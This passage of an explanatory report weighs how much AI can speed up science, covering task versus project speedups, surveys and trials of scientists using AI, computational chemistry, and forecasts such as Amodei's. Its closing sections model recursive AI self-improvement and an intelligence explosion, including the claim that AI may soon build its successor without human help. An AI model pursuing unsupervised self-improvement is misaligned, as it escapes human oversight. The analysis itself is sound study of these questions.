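steps, where a is a constant. The part that multiplies a × n does shrink towards zero, as the refutation requires, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.90 for a billion. Earlier algorithms already solved 3-SAT in about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n). If a is 1, the new algorithm needs fewer steps only when there are more than about 10¹⁶⁸ variables. A smaller constant would bring that point much closer. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

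AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improved a method for matrix multiplication, which scientific programs use constantly. A language model rewrites a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, from Volker Strassen's 1969 method, was 49. A program can treat a larger matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and apply the new method again inside each block, which saves about 2% of the multiplications at every level. For matrices with 4,096 rows, six levels would save about 12%. Extra additions and the time needed to move data could cancel some or all of that saving.

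### How far to revise beliefs about hardness

These hypotheses were disproved within a single month, which is a good reason to treat failed attempts as weaker evidence that a problem is hard. Human researchers can try only so many combinations of ideas, and Vassilevska Williams's experiment shows that a promising approach can go unused for years. The argument that no better functional exists because chemists have searched for 60 years is therefore weaker than it would have been in 2025.

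Beliefs with other support deserve more confidence. The new 3-SAT algorithm is far too slow to show that P equals NP. According to Fortnow, it would take a far better algorithm to show even the much weaker result that every problem in NP can be solved faster than exponentially. The QMA-hardness theorems about electrons also do not depend on the refuted hypotheses. So far, AI has refuted beliefs about exact exponents but not the broader beliefs.

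Settling a conjecture does not always make computation faster. Users care about the running time at the problem sizes they work with, which also depends on constant factors. If CCSD(T)'s exponent fell from 7 to 6.9992, making a molecule ten times larger would multiply the running time by a factor only 0.2% smaller than before. Local coupled cluster lowered the exponent to nearly 1 for many molecules, without a strong theoretical guarantee, and made calculations on whole proteins possible. An AI working on chemistry would do more good by looking for gains of this kind.

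### What chemistry lacks

Mathematicians can check a finished proof completely. If Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement is right, the result holds in every case, including those nobody has examined. A chemist can only test a new functional on a sample of molecules and hope it works on the rest. The functional Skala did well on the molecules it was tested on but put the atoms in crystals too close together. The reference energies used in such tests can also be wrong, as Koh and colleagues found for cytochrome P450.

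Some calculations in chemistry can be partly checked. In methods such as the density matrix renormalization group, a correctly computed energy is never below the true ground-state energy of the model, so the lower of two results is closer to the truth. An AI could therefore search for better wavefunctions as it searches for larger networks, scoring each attempt automatically. But the score does not show how far the best attempt is from the true energy, just as a record network does not show that a larger one is impossible. Coupled cluster, the most widely used of the accurate methods, does not allow this check because its energies can fall below the true one.

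Chemists also wait longer for each score. A program can check a network of a few thousand nodes in seconds, while an accurate reference energy for a large molecule may take days to compute, if it can be computed at all. An AI system that needs thousands of rounds of trial and error can therefore finish them quickly for the network but not for the molecule. For questions about real materials, somebody eventually has to make a sample. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions, in which AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and simulations narrow them down to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has instrument time for only two.

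The closest match to mathematics is making existing chemistry programs faster without changing their answers. An AI can rewrite a coupled cluster program, run the old and new versions on the same small molecules, and compare the energies to many decimal places. Agreement on test cases is weaker evidence than a proof, but checking it is quick and requires no new measurements. A new approximation is meant to change the answers, so comparing it with the old program can't show whether the new answers are better.

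## Measured speedups: from faster tasks to faster projects

AI can speed up a single scientific task far more than the project it belongs to. Biomni, an AI agent from Stanford University, analysed more than 450 files of data from wearable sensors in 35 minutes. According to Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026), the same job would take a human expert about three weeks. That is a task speedup of about 200, counted in working hours. But researchers first had to find 30 people to wear the sensors and wait for the data. If that took 12 weeks, the project shrank from 15 weeks to 12, a project speedup of only 1.25.

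### A formula for a whole project

Suppose that a fraction p of a project's time goes to steps that AI makes s times faster, while the other steps take as long as before. Then

project speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Here 1 − p is the share of the old time that AI doesn't affect, and p/s is what the other share shrinks to. The project speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

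Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 weeks of reasoning (reading, planning, analysis and writing) and 40 weeks of laboratory work. If AI makes the reasoning 100 times faster, the reasoning takes 0.6 weeks, but the project still takes 40.6 weeks, so it is about 2.5 times faster overall. The table also shows what happens if the laboratory work speeds up.

| Reasoning | Laboratory | New length | Project speedup |
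|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | Unchanged | 70 weeks | 1.4 |
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 46 weeks | 2.2 |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 40.6 weeks | 2.5 |
| 100 times faster | 2 times faster | 20.6 weeks | 4.9 |
| 100 times faster | 25 times faster | 2.2 weeks | 45 |

Making the reasoning 10 times faster saves 54 weeks. Making it 100 times faster saves only 5.4 weeks more, whereas doubling the speed of the laboratory work then saves another 20.

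The split in this example is realistic for some fields. Physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science, according to *Anthropic* (2026), Radar Digital's news report on a study by Anthropic.

The 45-fold speedup in the last row requires every part of the project to speed up. Suppose that 5 of the 100 weeks go to something that can't be sped up, such as waiting for mice to age, and the work in the other 95 weeks speeds up 45-fold. The project then takes about 7 weeks, and the overall speedup falls to 14-fold.

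### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that a project keeps the same steps, people do them one after another, and the laboratory runs all the experiments it would have run without AI. AI could change each of these.

Skipping experiments could help the most. If AI chose experiments so well that the laboratory needed only a quarter of them, the 40 weeks of laboratory work would shrink to 10, even with each experiment taking as long as before. With reasoning 100 times faster, the project would take 10.6 weeks, a speedup of 9.4.

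Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two cases involving Co-Scientist, an AI agent that proposes, criticizes and ranks hypotheses. In the first, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Having this list early on could have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to confirm that the top explanation was right.

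In the other case, Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Luck could easily explain this result. If two of five drugs work, three picked at random will include both 30% of the time.

Emma Lundberg's laboratory at Stanford has designed a larger test, which compares how well human experts and Claude choose genes that affect primary cilia, antenna-like structures on cells. The laboratory's experiments on gene function can cost more than $20,000 each, so biologists usually test only the few hundred genes they consider most promising. A screen of the whole genome will then show which genes matter. The test was still under way when Anthropic described it in January 2026. In the TasteVal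 experiments, AI already chose experiments efficiently in AI research, but the cilia test would be better evidence of how well it chooses them in biology.

The speedup also depends on whether steps overlap. In many projects, people analyse one experiment while the next is running. If 20 of the 60 weeks of reasoning overlap with laboratory work, the project takes 80 weeks instead of 100. Even instant reasoning would leave 40 weeks of laboratory work, so the speedup could not exceed 2. In this case the formula overstates the speedup from AI. A laboratory can also shorten the project by using more machines to run experiments at the same time, as long as the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

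The formula also treats each project separately, but projects often share equipment. Suppose an electron microscope can handle ten samples a week and scientists used to submit eight. If AI helps them prepare twenty promising samples a week, the queue grows by ten every week. A project could then take longer than it would have before AI.

### Estimates for biomedical research

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for a value for s in the formula. They divided biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading earlier work to publishing the results, of which only carrying out the experiments is physical. They concluded that current general-purpose AI could make research about 2 times faster, and that future systems needing little or no supervision could speed up mental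 tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. Applied to the 100-week project, these future figures give the 45-fold speedup in the last row of the table.

The published comparisons behind these estimates vary widely.

| Task | Without AI or automation | With it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing measurements of individual cells | 10–20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–4 |
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 |
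| Finding genes whose activity differs between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140 |
| Completing a research cycle on a computer | 7–14 weeks | 8 hours | 150–300 |
| Making 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Running 688 chemical experiments | Half a day each | 8 days in total | About 40 |

Most of the very large speedups do not come from experiments in which people and AI did the same work. The human time for the encyclopedia article is what editors say they need. The human time for the gene analysis is what two service facilities reported for that type of job. Their jobs may have included work the AI did not do, such as talking to the customer or dealing with faulty data.

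The 150-fold speedup for the research cycle includes nights and weekends in the human time, since seven weeks contain 1,176 hours, or 147 times eight hours. With a 40-hour week, the speedup would be 35 to 70 times. Calendar time is a reasonable measure because AI does work at night, but it reflects people's working hours as well as their speed.

The 40-fold speedup for chemical experiments comes mostly from running them in parallel. The robot handled 16 samples at once. If it ran them in batches, it completed 43 batches in eight days, or one about every four and a half hours. A chemist who needs half a working day for one experiment takes about as long as the robot took for a batch. The robot therefore gained a factor of 16 from parallel samples and most of the rest from working around the clock.

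In one protein-engineering project, AI-guided testing took six months, compared with the usual 6 to 12, a measured speedup of 1- to 2-fold. The team thought that better planning could raise this to 3- to 6-fold, and continuous operation to 15- to 50-fold. The last range is closest to the 25-fold estimate for physical work, but nobody has measured a speedup in that range.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite a drug company's report that AI helped it get from discovery to a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. That would make a large part of the project more than three times as fast. The company still had to test the candidate in people. If trials and approval took another eight years, the whole project would take about 9.5 years instead of 13.5, making it about 1.4 times as fast.

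Hebenstreit and colleagues considered only faster versions of today's research methods in their estimates. The speedup from AI could be larger than they estimated if simulations replaced biological experiments, but they left out this possibility because its effect is hard to predict.

They also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments but found large gains plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight considered the scientific community's uptake of new tools a critical bottleneck. Eight people are a small sample, but their doubts concern the steps that matter most in the formula. Writing and communication take about 16% of scientists' research time, according to Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean-language summary of Anthropic's study. Making that part 100 times faster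 would make a project only about 1.2 times faster.

### What scientists report

A survey by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech reports that scientists save nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI and put most of that time back into research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). For someone who used to work 40 hours a week, the same work would now take about 33 hours, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

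The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). The formula predicts this if reasoning has become faster and laboratory work has not.

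Another possible explanation for the backlog is that AI has made it easier to write down weak hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026) for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. He suspects that many are worth investigating. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so shorter projects may also be less ambitious.

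Almost nine in ten of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it gains only about five and a quarter hours, and the speedup for a 40-hour week falls from 1.2 to 1.15. According to Gamble, scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, which in those fields often means a laboratory test.

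All these figures are the scientists' own estimates. Hall notes that the study recruited them through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users. The scientists also had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

Such guesses can differ greatly even among people who worked on the same project. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a group of scientists used AI to write an assessment of climate research and then estimated how much it had sped up their work. All of them reported a speedup of at least 2x, but 54% put it at 2x to 3x and 31% at more than 10x. Nobody wrote the same assessment without AI, so it is impossible to tell whose estimate was closest.

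Records of what scientists ask AI to do avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified about 207,000 research sessions by task. Data gathering takes 29% of scientists' research time but accounted for about 12% of sessions, according to Park. Data analysis takes 28% of their time and accounted for 34% of sessions in Claude and 48% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks least suited to AI, which include most physical work. The time shares are estimates from a dataset that researchers built with a language model, so small differences mean little.

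OpenAI's data show a similar concentration. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests.

Scientists could hand over more work to AI than they do now. Anthropic estimates that current AI, if fully used, could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's Chinese news article *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Removing 38% of the time would make a study 1.6 times faster if its steps were done one after another. These figures come from a model of what AI can do, and no one has yet observed a speedup of that size across ordinary studies.

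### Evidence from finished work

A randomized trial is a better test than a survey because it compares people who differ, on average, only in their access to AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes one that began in March 2026. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents (AI programs that write and run code). It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. It then surveyed them and a control group over six months.

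The scientists with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They did not submit or post more papers.

This result doesn't prove that coding agents fail to speed up projects. Many social science papers take longer than six months, so some of the extra projects may still lead to publications. The trial also measured the effect of only a fairly small increase in AI use, since 42% of the scientists with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

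Even so, the trial shows why a count of new projects is a poor measure of progress. If people start more projects but finish them at the old rate, the number of unfinished projects grows. Possible reasons for the lack of extra papers include slow data collection, writing, discussions with co-authors and the trial's short length. Slow chemistry experiments can't explain it, because most social scientists don't run them.

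Scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But scientists who were already more productive may also have been quicker to try new tools, and random assignment would remove that difference between the groups.

A 2024 study once seemed to supply the missing evidence for laboratory research. A doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a large company had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams among its 1,018 materials scientists. According to the study, the teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, linked to the paper, and many other writers cited it.

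In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked for the paper to be removed from the public server where the student had posted it. The figures are therefore no evidence about AI either way. Forecasts made before that date may still rely on them.

### Faster work in computational chemistry

Many projects in computational chemistry need no laboratory, so AI could speed up a larger share of the work. In 2025, language models still seemed to matter little to the people who develop the field's methods. In *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, the blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in the field and works in it, reported on a conference with about 250 participants. About a quarter of the talks and posters concerned machine learning, but speakers mentioned language models only in two passing jokes.

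The participants did value machine-learned potentials, which all three professors on a panel about AI named as a promising use. These potentials make computations faster but not more accurate, since they inherit DFT's errors.

Two better-known projects had disappointed the field. DM21, a machine-learned functional that DeepMind published in 2021, gave good results for about 70% of the compounds in a later independent test. For the other 30%, the calculation did not converge. The team at A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of new materials, but another group examined the data and concluded that none of them had been new at the time of publication.

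titotal also quotes a colleague who doubted that neural networks would make reliable functionals, because they can produce a jagged energy landscape in which a program struggles to find the lowest point. Skala's results on ordinary molecules weaken that objection, though they don't remove it for solids. The conference was also only one event, and titotal counted the posters quickly. Participants who used language models to write code might not have mentioned it in a talk.

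AI agents have since spread through the field, as the count by Dral and colleagues showed. At the University of Bonn, the chemist Michael Peintinger directed a team of AI agents that wrote almost all of vibe-qc, a general program for calculating the electronic structure of molecules and crystals. The first comprehensive version took about ten weeks, according to the university's *Electrons Reveal What Will Happen in the Test Tube* (2026). Groups of chemists have usually taken years to write programs of this size. But Peintinger did not run a comparison without AI, so the exact speedup is unknown.

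Peintinger spent part of the time checking the agents' work, since he had to review every suggestion. On the first day, an agent suggested treating a lithium atom with a method that puts all electrons in pairs, although lithium has three. He found other errors only when he compared the results with those of an independent program. In one comparison, the two programs disagreed although both were right, because they treated the atoms' inner electrons differently and so calculated different quantities. Peintinger considers a method ready for use only after it passes such comparisons.

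Vibe-qc uses existing methods, so it did not make quantum chemistry more accurate. A correct version should reproduce those methods' answers, including their errors. For diamond, it gave almost the same energy gap as another program. For the energy needed to start a chemical reaction, a simplified method in the tests gave significantly different results from more demanding ones. Peintinger points out that only laboratory measurements can show how close a prediction is to reality. So far, he has used the program mainly for tests.

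Researchers at the Fritz Haber Institute in Berlin used language models to search for stable elpasolites, a family of crystals that combine four elements in a fixed pattern. A language model proposed compositions, a program estimated the energy released when each crystal forms from its elements, and the model used these results to make better proposals. Their paper, *General-Purpose AI Models Accelerate the Search for New Materials* (2026), reports that general-purpose language models found stable, low-energy materials more effectively than specialized generative models did. The language models improved the choice of which crystals to evaluate, but they did not make the energy estimates more accurate.

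An invented example shows how much a laboratory can gain from better proposals and from better accuracy. Suppose a program screens 10,000 candidate materials, of which 1% are stable. It passes all the stable ones and 5% of the unstable ones. The laboratory has time to make only 20 of the materials that pass.

| Change to the search | Candidates that pass | Stable materials among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
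| None | 595 | About 3 |
| Ten times more candidates | 5,950 | About 3 |
| Half as many wrong passes | About 350 | About 6 |
| 5% of proposals stable instead of 1% | 975 | About 10 |

Screening ten times faster gives the laboratory a longer list of candidates, but its 20 attempts yield the same number of stable materials because the list contains the same share of mistakes. A more accurate calculation roughly doubles the yield. Better proposals triple it, but only if the AI finds materials that really are stable. An AI that searches for the lowest calculated energy may instead find the materials for which the calculation is most wrong. The laboratory would then use its 20 attempts on materials that only look stable because of errors in the functional.

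## Forecasts of faster science and what they assume

The leaders of AI companies expect far larger speedups than anyone has measured in ordinary research projects. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who expects a "golden era" of discovery within ten years, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects AI to help with "the discovery of all of physics". Neither quotation includes a checkable rate, but Amodei's forecast includes both a rate and the reasoning behind it.

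### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a field speedup of about ten. The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, runs as millions of copies, and can direct experiments through people or laboratory robots.

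An air force that is short of planes gains little from training more pilots, and Amodei thinks about intelligence in the same way. For each task, he asks how much more intelligence would help and what would run short instead. He lists five limiting factors:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells still take days to grow.
- Some questions need more data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
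- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, far more computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
- People impose constraints through laws, trial requirements and habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

What Amodei calls "intrinsic complexity" is different from intrinsic hardness. A computer may simulate a chaotic system with little computation and still predict it badly, because nobody knows the exact starting state.

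He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these factors over time. For biology, his argument has five premises:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living systems or changing them precisely.
2. Such tools reduce the problems of missing data and complexity, because they let biologists see or change one thing at a time.
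3. Biologists would make these discoveries at least ten times as often if the field had many more talented researchers.
4. Powerful AI would supply that talent.
5. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from the tools.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR illustrates the second premise. A biologist who compares people with and without a disease finds thousands of genetic differences and can't easily tell which ones matter. With CRISPR, the biologist can disable a single gene in otherwise identical cells and see what changes.

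To support the third premise, Amodei notes that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries also came from small, neglected projects, and some could have come years earlier. CRISPR, for example, comes from a bacterial immune system, and he says biologists had known of it for about 25 years before anyone used it for general gene editing.

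But developing CRISPR took data and experiments as well as ideas. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA in 1987 but did not know that it belonged to an immune system. They recognized this in 2005 by matching the DNA between the repeats to viral DNA, which required a database of viral sequences. Laboratory experiments confirmed it two years later. An AI might have saved many of the 25 years, but probably not all of them. The history of successful tools also leaves out the clever ideas that failed in the laboratory.

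The size of the forecast depends on the fifth premise. If the tools drive half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many tools would make the field only 5.5 times faster. Amodei forecasts a tenfold speedup because he expects the rest of the progress to speed up too.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would be speedups of at least a hundredfold, but experiments take a minimum amount of time, and a single year leaves less room for those that must follow one another. If engineers have to build and test a new microscope four times, and each round takes six months, the microscope takes two years. More AI can't shorten those rounds, but it could help develop hundreds of other tools during the same two years. Amodei's forecast therefore treats the time needed for successive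 experiments as the main limit, while allowing the number of projects to grow a great deal.

Some readers find this too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters object that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans. One doubts that anyone can be sure the bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI could put more thought into them than humanity has ever put into any topic. Another expects human-like robots to speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. Robots would shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled workers, but not the time it takes a mouse to age.

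Amodei had partly answered the first objection in a footnote. He expected AI to build better AI, but thought other factors would limit the effect on science. His 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI but puts more weight on AI improving AI. He writes that this loop has already started, and thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. The 5 to 10 years could therefore start sooner, but cells would still take as long to grow.

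### Clinical trials and rentosertib

Drug development is the most direct test of Amodei's forecast, because a new drug has to work in people. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that regulation and clinical trials will limit medicine more than ever as AI speeds up the earlier steps. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. They also produce the human data that researchers need to train better models, so slow trials prolong the data shortage.

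One of Teslo's examples is KJ, a baby whose life was saved by a gene-editing therapy that scientists designed for him alone. She says that scientists know enough to treat other children, but that manufacturing the therapies is too expensive, partly because of regulatory requirements.

Teslo also cites Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen for decades, even as scientific tools have become much more powerful. Better science has therefore not been enough by itself, though better predictions may still be useful. She notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade. She attributes this partly to genetic evidence, which helps companies choose drugs that are more likely to work, and partly to a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

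AI helped bring rentosertib, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), to the candidate stage in 18 months. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, reached that stage in early 2021 and dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Testing and approval would then have taken roughly nine years, and faster discovery could not have shortened that time.

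Better reasoning could help design the trial, but the company still has to observe whether patients' lungs get worse more slowly with the drug than without it.

Amodei agrees that trials involve too much bureaucracy, but he thinks much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work. Under common statistical standards, a trial that compares two equal groups needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the typical variation between people. A drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 people per group, while one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. Recruiting 50 people is much quicker than recruiting 800. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. Covid vaccines based on mRNA took nine months to win approval, and Amodei thinks they should have taken about two.

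If AI finds drugs with much larger effects, trials could become shorter as well as smaller. But even a small trial has to last long enough for the effect to appear. This is a particular problem for drugs against ageing, and Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models will allow faster tests of these drugs.

AI could also speed up the field without shortening any trial. Roughly one in ten drug candidates that enter human trials wins approval. If better predictions raised this to two in ten, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. Each drug would still take as long, so Teslo is right that reasoning does not remove the wait.

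### Waiting time in ordinary biology

Biologists also spend a lot of time waiting before any drug reaches a trial. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman, 2026) lists some of the reasons. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and most applicants have to revise and resubmit for years. Recruiting volunteers can take years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Ethics committees, peer reviewers and contracts between universities add further delays.

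If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's timeline, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman uses the 5% only as an illustration. Anthropic's median estimate is much higher, at 38%, but it measures researcher hours, not calendar time, and AI can save a biologist hours of analysis without shortening the time mice take to mature.

The biologist could use the saved hours to run a second project at the same time. If there were funding for it and room for more mice, the field would produce more results, even though no project would finish sooner.

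Blekhman's main example is Capable, a startup in San Francisco that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. The company also set up its own facility for testing on mice, got its experimental procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from AI.

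The example also shows that some of these delays are avoidable. Capable could remove the wait for approvals or staff without speeding up the mouse experiments, as long as it had money and a reason to plan ahead. AI that produces many promising drug designs gives companies a stronger reason to plan ahead, so some of the speedup could be an indirect effect of AI.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity gains came in the late 1990s, after firms had changed how they worked. Blekhman expects AI's gains in science to follow a similar path, possibly more slowly, so the main limit in this forecast is how fast institutions change.

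### Four things that could become scarce

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, sets aside the question of when AI will be good enough. DeBardeleben assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all the scientific work that people do through a computer, and asks what would then limit science. He expects four things to become scarce:

- selection, or deciding which ideas deserve further work
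- physical access to instruments, materials and observations
- validation, or working out which claims the evidence supports
- institutional choice, in which someone with authority sets priorities, accepts risks and answers for the outcome

DeBardeleben argues that AI's help is limited where a task needs something that reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement that nobody has made, or the authority and public legitimacy of an institution. He is responding to an objection he takes seriously, that selecting ideas and checking claims both involve reasoning, so AI should make them easier too.

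The reply is convincing for physical access, but it weakens the case for four separate scarcities. Even after AI has compared all the proposals, the laboratory has too few instruments and someone has to decide whose priorities count. If AI has checked all the reasoning behind a claim, any remaining doubt comes mainly from missing evidence. That leaves physical access and institutional choice, which are scarce in different ways. A laboratory director can't create more time on a particle accelerator this week, but could let AI approve routine experiments if the laboratory accepted the risk.

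AI may also remain poor at selection for some time. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues, whose AI system built a network of scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the network further from its starting point, although the system kept finding new links between them. By then, a fresh starting point or a real experiment might have been more useful than another round of reasoning.

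A set of proposals can also share a hidden weakness. If ten experiments each have an independent 70% chance of giving a useful result, all ten will fail about 6 times in a million. If they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 70% chance of being right, all ten will fail 30% of the time. An AI that scores each proposal separately could give both sets the same scores. DeBardeleben recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn their main assumptions.

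Laboratories can measure whether AI is good at selecting candidates. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay proposes testing a few lower-ranked candidates alongside the top ones over many rounds. If the lower-ranked candidates succeed just as often, the ranking adds nothing.

### The case for a golden age

In *A golden age of science is coming*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) recalls that, not long ago, many researchers worried that science was running out of easy discoveries and that each advance took more researchers than the last. Smith is more optimistic because he thinks AI can do things that human researchers cannot, even in groups. If he is right, AI would do more than add researchers to a field where each new one contributes less.

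The proof that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis gives this argument some support. Most of the ingredients already existed, and Claude found a combination that experts had come close to but missed. One researcher can read only a small part of the literature, and a group has to pass ideas between people who know different parts of it. An AI that knows much more of it can try combinations that no group would have thought to discuss.

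Smith assumes that science has been held back by the amount and kind of reasoning available. That fits problems where the obstacle is finding a method, but more or different reasoning alone can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is also consistent with very fast progress. Smith cites a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and other economists. Its best-known example is computer chips. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the research effort behind chips grew about 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of research effort.

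### When research feeds on itself

Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the Jones model, where dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β), the ratio is

r = λ / β

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the technology being improved is AI itself. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research effort L grows in proportion to the efficiency A. Replacing L with A gives

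dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as AI improves if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows because the extra researchers do not make up for the increasing difficulty of the problems.

The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 1.

| r | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
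|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 1.6 months | About 10 days |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The data behind these estimates are limited, and the low end of the range is close enough to 1 that a small error would change the prediction from acceleration to a gradual slowdown.

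An r above 1 is not enough by itself to cause an explosion. Chips had an r of about 5 and no explosion followed, because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. AI still does only part of AI research, so the feedback from better AI to more AI research is also incomplete.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how much improvements in AI speed up AI research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain on the index has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. That figure would have to be about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power.

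Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because each further advance takes more effort and resources. His chart uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. The answer therefore depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

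Even a strong loop would not run forever, although the simplest growth models predict infinite progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that software and chips must both reach physical limits eventually, and that progress could slow long before then.

### Whether reasoning can replace other inputs

The estimates of r also assume that a shortage of another input won't stop progress. Whether it would depends on how well reasoning can replace that input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits how much more of the other can help, as with pilots and planes. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

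A common formula for the output of research is

output = (½ × R^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

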